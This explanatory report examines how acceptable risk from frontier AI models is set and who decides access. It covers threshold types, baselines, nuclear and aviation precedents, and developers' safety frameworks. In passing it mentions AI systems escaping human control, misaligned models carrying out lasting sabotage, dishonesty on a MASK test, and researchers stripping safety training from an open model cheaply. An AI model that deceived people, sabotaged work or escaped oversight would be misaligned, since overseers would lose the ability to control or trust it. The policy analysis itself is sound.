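# Who should decide acceptable levels of AI risk and who gets access to powerful models

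## What is being decided when someone accepts an AI risk or grants access to a model?

The acceptable risk from a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model is the amount of risk that a decision-maker is willing to let people bear in return for the expected benefits. Decisions about access determine which people and organisations may use a model, and on what terms. The few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made most of these decisions themselves, although governments have begun to get involved. Most of the people who would suffer if a decision turned out badly have no say in it.

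The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about viruses, nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces much of the danger to a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a finished model. The harms it considers include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons and, more speculatively, AI systems escaping human control. A company that goes ahead with training or release accepts some level of risk, even if nobody there has written that level down.

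### Risk, and three ways to limit it

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act shows that EU law defines it the same way. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes regulating AI through risk budgets, defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period. An analyst calculates this by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then adding up the results.

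Suppose, as an invented example, that without a certain new model the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1.0% a year, which makes 10 expected deaths a year. A developer releases the model, some would-be attackers find it useful, and the chance rises to 1.2%, or 12 expected deaths. The model has added 2 expected deaths a year.

Published estimates have the same shape and much larger numbers. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers AI systems that would help many more science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and to plan an attack with it. In that scenario the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. (Dividing one figure by the other gives an average toll of about 1.4 million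 deaths per epidemic, so the result leans heavily on how bad such an epidemic would be.)

Someone who wants to limit risk can state the limit in three different units.

A **risk threshold** is a limit stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. An example is "No model may add more than 1 expected death a year from attacks of this kind", which the invented model would fail. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the most principled kind of limit because it refers directly to what people care about. But the estimates are still unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might want to misuse them.

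A **capability threshold** is a limit defined by what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and is used as a stand-in for risk. Testers can check for an ability far more easily than they can estimate a death toll, so most developers' safety frameworks (their published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards) rely on these limits. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as how many people are trying to cause it.

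A **compute threshold** is a limit stated as the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, providers have extra duties for models above 10^25 arithmetical operations. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Developers know this number early, and it is hard to dispute. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better data and algorithms can yield more capability from the same computing power, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. A fixed threshold can also become outdated. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

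Koessler and colleagues also propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then map how a capability could lead to harm and set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed that limit. From then on, testers only have to check for the capability. This order seems right, but analysts still have to estimate the risk in the second step, which is difficult. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not yet determine them.

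In practice the units get mixed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, the law uses computing power to select the models it covers, then describes the harm it aims to prevent as a "foreseeable and material risk" of, among other things, contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or causing $1 billion in damage. The law quantifies severity but not likelihood. The invented attack is easily severe enough to count, but someone must still judge whether an extra 0.2 percentage points a year is "material".

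### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Risk-management standards treat deciding whether a risk is acceptable as a separate step from estimating it. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which people first work out how likely and how severe a harm is (risk analysis) and then compare the result with criteria for what is acceptable (risk evaluation).

Estimating is largely a factual task. To get from 1.0% to 1.2%, an analyst has to ask how many people would attempt such an attack, where past attempts failed, and how much the model helps at those points. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on historical frequencies, case studies and review by specialists in each field. The answers may be badly wrong, but more evidence could correct them. Values enter mainly through the choice of what to count. Koessler and colleagues show how a limit might cover harm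 by malicious users but not harm to workers displaced by AI. Someone must also choose how many years ahead to look.

Even if the estimate of 2 extra expected deaths is exactly right, someone still has to decide whether to accept that risk and release the model.

Suppose the same model speeds up medical research and saves 50 lives a year. Many people would call that a good bargain, but others would object that the 50 people saved and the 2 killed are different people, and that nobody asked the 2. Or suppose another three months of work on safeguards would lower the chance from 1.2% to 1.1%. More data about attackers will not settle whether preventing one expected death a year is worth delaying the medical research by three months.

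The figure of 2 deaths a year is also an average. On these numbers, the model causes about one additional attack every 500 years, which kills 1,000 people at once. A society may reasonably fear that single disaster more than a steady 2 deaths a year, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries often set separate limits for the death of an individual and for events that kill many people at once.

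The estimate itself is also uncertain. If the plausible range runs from 1.0% to 3%, a cautious decision-maker and a bold one can agree on every fact and still make different decisions. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts from AI companies, the nuclear industry and aviation discussed how to set such limits at an international summit on AI. They accepted that the question "how safe is safe enough?" is full of value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. A virologist's expertise gives them special authority over the 1.2% estimate, but not over whether 2 deaths are acceptable.

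### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The example compares the world with the model to the world without it. The difference is the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Analysts often prefer this measure because the total risk of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. A rise from 1.0% to 1.2% can be reported as an increase of 20% or of 0.2 percentage points, and the first sounds much worse. Koessler and colleagues recommend the absolute figure because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

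The harder problem is choosing the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines in use for AI: what humans can do unaided, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose a rival released a similar model last month, which raised the yearly chance of the attack to 1.2%, and a second such model would leave it there. Compared with the world of 2023, before either release, the new model is part of a change that added 2 expected deaths a year, but compared with the rival's model, it adds none. The facts are the same in both cases, so whether the model passes depends only on the baseline.

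The competitor baseline has a sensible argument behind it. If attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model burden its users and protect hardly anyone. Williams and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that its conditions often hold. A company can easily misjudge a rival model's capabilities or safeguards. Some harms, such as dangerous health advice, grow with the number of people using any weakly protected model. Attackers may also combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

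Small increases also add up. If five releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of the attack by 0.2 points over the previous release, every developer can truthfully report 2 extra expected deaths. After the fifth, the yearly chance is 2.0% and the total is 10 extra expected deaths, a level that nobody decided to accept. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, and its review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. A fixed baseline from before modern AI would show the total increase, but it would also attribute to the fifth developer a rise that the other four mostly caused.

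For some dangers, the comparison hardly works. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there is no earlier rate of AI systems escaping human control to subtract. For models whose files anyone can download, a comparison made on the day of release may also go out of date, because *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that users can later modify a model in ways that weaken the safeguards testers examined.

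### The range of access

Access to a model comes in degrees, not just "open" or "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, access through a developer's own website or app, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. More open access makes outside research and auditing easier but control harder. In a staged release, the developer also decides when to widen access. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible misuse as it went. Such plans can fail. In 2022, the files of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

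*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why it is worth having options between withholding a model and releasing it fully. An AI model is both information, in the form of files that people can copy, and a tool that people can use. A developer who keeps the files on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. It needs controls on who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification so that users cannot easily remove the limits on use.

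Withholding part of the information works less well. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about offensive replies. They published the model without the final piece of code, which produces text. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, while those who didn't couldn't generate replies at all.

For the decisions that developers and governments now face, five steps cover most of the range.

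| Access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only use | The developer's own staff and systems | All use, unless somebody steals the files |
| Trusted partners | Organisations that the developer or a government has chosen | Future use, but not results the partners already hold |
| Verified users | People or organisations that pass a check of identity or purpose | Single accounts or particular abilities, though users can share logins |
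| Public access | Anyone who signs up | Accounts and abilities, though banned users may return under new names |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing from copies already made |

The second and third rows are forms of restricted release. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that the company did this to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Both forms depend on the model staying on servers the developer controls. A partner that receives the model files can pass them on, and the developer may never find out.

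The developer loses the most control in the last row, where the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. The developer can then no longer monitor use, block an abuser or repair a fault in anyone's copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for under $200 of computing. But not everyone can run a published model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on one's own machines required at least $200,000 of specialised chips. A free chat website may reach far more people, including careless and malicious ones.

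### Why the two decisions belong together

Toh and Jain argue that debates about release conflate how capable a system may become with who may obtain it. Separating the two questions helps us think clearly, but any answer to the question about risk depends on assumptions about who has access.

The 1.2% figure in the invented example applies to a model that is open to the public, though the example did not say so. If the developer gave the model only to 50 vetted organisations, the chance of an attack might rise to only 1.01%, or 0.1 extra expected deaths a year. If those organisations ran the systems that attackers target, and used the model to fix weaknesses in them, the chance could even fall below 1.0%. If the developer released the weights openly, the chance might reach 1.5%, and the developer would have no way to lower it again if that estimate proved too low. These figures are also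 invented, but they all describe the same model with the same capabilities.

Expert forecasts also suggest that risk depends on safeguards as well as a model's ability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, studied the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. A summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports answers from 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI ability but a set of safeguards in place, the estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4%. The safeguards included keeping model weights closed, blocking attempts to trick models into helping, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so the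 forecasts cannot show how much of the fall comes from limits on access. They are also opinions about a hypothetical world.

A limit on risk can also determine who gets access. An official who caps the invented model at 1 extra expected death a year has, in effect, ruled out public access and permitted release to the 50 organisations. A company that picks 50 partners has chosen a level of risk, even if nobody there calculated one. It has also chosen who benefits, because a hospital that isn't on the list is exposed to whatever danger the model adds but can't use it to find the holes in its own software.

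## How do nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries decide how much risk is acceptable?

Engineers and regulators were debating how safe is safe enough decades before anyone built a frontier AI model. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had three ways to answer the question: look at the risks people already take, ask people what risks they would accept, or weigh a technology's costs against its benefits. All three have serious weaknesses, but regulators still had to choose numbers for acceptable risk, and many copied each other's.

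### Three methods and their weaknesses

The American engineer Chauncey Starr took the first route in 1969. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he argued that society had reached acceptable balances between benefit and harm through trial, error and correction, so accident records should reveal them. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a yardstick for nuclear plants. He also found that people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

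Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. In their best fits, voluntary risk rose with something closer to the square of the benefit than the cube, and involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily. The two fitted curves crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them. Reasonable changes of method also moved the points substantially. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American, while another approach gave about $100. Otway and Cohen agreed that people accept more risk when they have some control over it, but they doubted that these data could measure the difference.

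Even with better data, accident records would show what risks people ran, but not what they believed about those risks or what alternatives they had. A method that relies on trial and error is also little help with a disaster that would leave no survivors to correct the mistake.

In a study published in 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and several colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They thought most of the existing risks were too high. This is a problem for Starr's method, which assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with. But when the participants adjusted each risk to a level they would accept, they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later commissioned *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff,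 Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a critical guide to the subject.

Survey answers can also reflect mistaken perceptions of risk. The same group of psychologists acknowledged this in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), warning that people respond to the hazards they perceive, so faulty perceptions will misdirect efforts at protection. Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. People may be partly mistaken about the danger, but they may also reasonably care about things other than the death toll. A survey can't easily separate the two.

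The third method, cost-benefit analysis, converts every effect into money and favours a project if the benefits exceed the costs. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, calls it very likely the most used economic method in the United States for judging technologies, from gas terminals to food dyes. The method requires a price for the risk of death. US agencies get this price from studies of wages, according to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*. The studies found that American workers who face an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of a fatal accident each year earn about $61 more. Among 100,000 such workers, one extra death is expected, and together they earn an extra $6.1 million. Agencies treat that sum as the value of preventing one death.

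At that price, the invented model from the previous section, which adds 2 expected deaths a year, does $12.2 million of harm a year. Any larger benefit would justify releasing it, even if the developer received all the money and all the deaths fell on people who had never heard of the model. The price is also questionable because it assumes that the extra pay compensates workers for danger. Otway and Cohen noted that large American coal mines generally paid more than small ones despite having fewer accidents. The price is also based on tiny risks, and a worker who takes $61 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying would not accept certain death for $6.1 million.

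### The limits regulators chose

Agencies often use cost-benefit analysis to judge individual projects and rules, but Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had used it systematically to set an acceptable level of risk. Most appear to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries. This may be why so many use the same limit for one person's risk of death, 1 in a million a year.

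The table gives some actual limits. They come from Koessler and colleagues and from *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of four industries by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

| Body | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | Death of a member of the public, per plant per year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
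| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Damage to the reactor core, per reactor per year | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large release of radioactivity, per reactor per year | Below 1 in 1 million |
| US Federal Aviation Administration | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, per flight-hour | No more than 1 in 1 billion |

These numbers measure different things. The UK's 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a particular person dies, while the American 1 in 10,000 is the chance of damaging a reactor core, which may kill nobody. A country running 100 reactors exactly at the American limit should expect one damaged core a century. France's limit for the same accident is ten times stricter.

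The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has broader safety goals for people who live near a plant, one for the risk to individuals within 1 mile and another for the risk to the population within 50 miles. When the commission set these goals in 1983, it compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing way to generate electricity. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, looked instead at the risks of everyday activities such as driving. Both approaches are versions of Starr's method, which remains in use despite criticism of his equations.

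Between the two UK limits, an operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator can stop only when the cost of a further improvement would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. According to Behrens and Özcan, the operator submits a safety case, a document that sets out the hazards and argues that the operator has reduced them far enough, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges each plant individually.

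In another invented example, a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 yearly risk of death, and a new cooling system would halve that risk. Over 30 years, the system would prevent 0.3 expected deaths, worth about $1.8 million at the American price of $6.1 million per death. If the system costs $3 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to install it, because $3 million is not grossly out of proportion to $1.8 million. If it cost $300 million, the operator could refuse. Critics call the principle vague and say it can stifle innovation, and it leaves the regulator to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

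Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances, the UK's Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly chance below 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss environment office set its figure for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Some regulators also tighten the limit faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes 100 times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 10 million for 100 people and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

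For medicines, by contrast, a drug company must show through trials that the benefits to patients outweigh the harms, so an approved cancer drug can be far more dangerous than an approved headache pill. Regulators keep collecting data after approval and can revise their decisions.

Behrens and Özcan found the same division of labour in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. Governments define what counts as safe enough, and companies must prove that they meet the standard. In late 2024, they judged that AI had reversed this arrangement, because AI companies were defining acceptable risk for themselves. But setting an official limit does not ensure that companies meet it. Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard was already in place when two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Boeing had not told regulators or pilots critical facts about an automated flight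 control system that pushed both planes into a dive.

### How AI compares on one insider's estimate

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. His personal estimate of the chance was ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Spread evenly over ten years, the lower bound of 10% is about 1% a year. The UK tolerates a risk of death of at most 0.01% a year for any one person living near a nuclear plant. On this estimate, AI exposes everyone on Earth to about 100 times that limit, and about 10,000 times the level the UK considers broadly acceptable.

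The first of several gaps in the comparison is that the 10% is one person's judgement, not based on a record of past events or engineering analysis. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Other prominent people have given similar numbers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, at 10% to 20%, but these are also guesses. The conclusion does not depend on the figure being accurate, though, because the ten-year chance would have to be below 0.1% for the yearly risk to fall within the UK's upper limit. If Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk from AI would still be ten times the limit.

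Spreading the risk evenly across years is also a simplification. According to MyJoyOnline, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried mainly about future systems that can improve themselves. On that view, this year's risk is well below 1% and some later year's is well above it. The UK limit also applies to one plant, while Hubinger's estimate covers the whole AI industry. If five companies were equally responsible, each company's share would be about 20 times the limit.

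The calculation leaves out the benefits. A dying patient may sensibly take a treatment that has a 10% chance of killing them, so Axios is not quite right that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. AI might bring medical and scientific advances far more valuable than one power station's electricity, and this could justify a looser limit. Koessler and colleagues distinguish between setting a limit, when regulators should consider benefits, and applying it, when a company usually can't exceed the limit by pointing to how useful its product is. Unlike the patient, most people exposed to AI have not consented to the risk. These limits do not settle the moral question of whether anyone can accept it for them.

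The last gap makes AI look safer than it should. The UK figure concerns one person's risk of death, but in an extinction everyone would die at once, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A 10% chance of losing 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. If we extended the Dutch formula to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 60 billion trillion a year. That limit is meaningless in practice, because the Dutch regulator wrote the formula for reactor accidents and nobody could show that a technology met it. The calculation does show that existing rules offer no sensible way to handle a risk of this size.

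### The case for and against numerical limits on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues think AI should have risk thresholds. One of their better arguments is that a company that has just spent a fortune training a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, which is harder to do if the limit was written down beforehand. A threshold also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so a worrying result can't just be reported and then ignored.

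Measuring different risks in expected deaths also lets a company compare them. If it limits its models' hacking and biological abilities separately, it may unknowingly allow ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other. A regulator that limits the risk itself doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be obsolete, and companies can look for cheaper or better ones. But the regulator must then check whether each company's risk estimate is sound, which takes a lot of expertise.

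Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and nobody holds a power company responsible for everything people do with its product. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but think a regulator can deal with it by specifying which harms count. They think the case for limits is strongest where a single event could do enormous damage and no downstream company can be held accountable.

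A harder objection is that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and dividing the work so that no single assessor can steer the total. For a biological attack, separate people might estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the pathogen, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. But this offers less protection against a bias that all the assessors share. If each of the five estimates is half what it should be, their product is 32 times too low.

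Setting a limit also requires value judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations. Companies already make these judgements implicitly, so Koessler and colleagues would rather they were debated openly, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make them.

Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. If the hypothetical model discussed earlier had a limit of 1 extra expected death a year and a plausible range of 0 to 20, a strict rule would make its release depend on which number in that range an analyst chose. They would instead treat the estimate as one consideration among several. If it exceeded the limit, the company might have to commission further tests from outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

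This is sensible, but it weakens the argument about timing, which depends on the limit being hard to ignore. A company that can treat its own threshold as advice can also persuade itself to ignore it. The compromise works much better if the person who can overrule the threshold doesn't profit from the release.

### Does AI lack the data that aviation has?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes the most common argument against copying aviation. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that aviation regulators set limits using empirical data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. There is little historical data on AI, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before. The Forum concludes that capability thresholds are a better compromise for now.

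At the summit discussion reported by the OECD, some experts replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. A shortage of past catastrophes is normal for a hazardous industry, which strengthens their reply. Nobody can confirm a limit of one in a billion per flight hour by watching a new aircraft, because a single plane would need to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. The nuclear industry could not wait for a million reactor-years to pass either. Engineers in both fields estimate how likely rare disasters are by breaking them into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a faulty sensor, that they can test or have seen many times.

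Analysts do know less about the smaller failures in AI than about those in other hazardous industries. Unlike valve failures, attacks are aimed at the weakest point in a safety system. Developers also have a poor understanding of why their models fail, and they replace those models within months. Ziosi and colleagues blame the speed of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on managing these risks. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise figure for AI risk, especially for a risk such as loss of human control. It is weaker for cybercrime, which was an established problem before AI and has left more evidence.

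A lack of data is also a poor argument for having no limit at all. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm would be severe and irreversible, and ignorance about such a harm is a reason to widen the margin. They also want companies to record near misses and small-scale harms, which would supply some of the missing data. In the meantime, the British approach to nuclear safety may be easier to borrow than aviation's, because it depends less on exact probabilities and more on the operator's ability to justify its safeguards. A nuclear operator that can't make a convincing case can lose its licence. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of missing data on the developer, and it could also keep some useful and harmless models off the market.

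## Who sets the limits on AI risk today?

The companies that build frontier models mostly set the limits themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have each written a safety framework, and people inside each company decide whether a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds. Public rules increasingly require companies to publish such a framework and follow it. But none of the main rules sets an acceptable level of risk, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator does so for people living near a plant.

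### What the companies' frameworks contain

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. A third covers misaligned systems (those pursuing goals their developer did not intend) that could carry out lasting sabotage. The fourth covers AI that dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI itself.

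For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is more demanding. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that a developer present a strong argument that its models won't make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy ideas with officials. It may well do more, but the policy does not require it to.

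Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

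Anthropic's threshold for new weapons sets a rough level of severity, an event at least as bad as COVID-19, but no probability. Someone at the company has to decide what counts as "significantly" more likely or as a "strong" argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up unprecedented ones. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision. A board committee oversees the process.

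In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law, although OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework defines serious harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the newer document's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the newer threshold but not the older one.

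Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also used capability thresholds, which it called Critical Capability Levels. In its February 2025 framework, Meta instead started from catastrophic outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and planned to assess whether a model would "uniquely enable" one, which would mean comparing the model with the tools attackers already had.

xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusual in having numerical limits for release. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check such limits more easily than a "strong argument". But the numbers describe behaviour on a test, and a model that gives dangerous answers 4% of the time would pass however much harm those answers could do.

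| Company and version | Kind of threshold | Who decides | What the text allows when competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities, plus the rate of AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Going ahead in most cases, but the board and trust must approve if the decision relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capabilities (High and Critical) | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Adjusting its safety requirements |
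| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Capabilities (Critical Capability Levels) | Internal safety councils | Making some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes that the model would uniquely enable | A leadership team | Releasing a model that adds little to what attackers already have |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on safety tests | Staff whom xAI makes responsible for each risk | The text appears to have no clause on this |

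### What happens when a competitor is less careful

Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

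According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company's new position is that it will not stop developing a dangerous model once a competitor has released a comparable one. The July text does commit Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that passes its threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

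More likely, several companies will be close together and at least one will be careless or secretive. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in that case, although Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both commitments require good evidence about rivals, so Anthropic is freer to go ahead when it knows less about them.

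The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use this freedom quietly. If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other companies' models, it must use its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

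OpenAI changed its rules in the same direction in 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new rules the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a change that would apply if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

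These clauses can reinforce one another, so one careless company could lead several others to lower their standards without breaking their own rules. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, and Meta's comparison becomes easier to pass because attackers already have more help. Google DeepMind may then decide that some costly protections no longer achieve much.

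### How far public rules set a level of risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five in the table, voluntarily promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments could contribute to the thresholds, but each company would choose its own. The promise made no exception for careless competitors, so Anthropic's 2026 policy fits awkwardly with it.

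Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, a company that signs the code must explain and justify how it will decide whether each major risk is acceptable. It would usually define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its estimates, and it may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria.

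The code lets each company choose where each tier begins, but the European Commission's AI Office can question a weak justification, which gives a public body some influence over that choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, because the code is only one way to show compliance.

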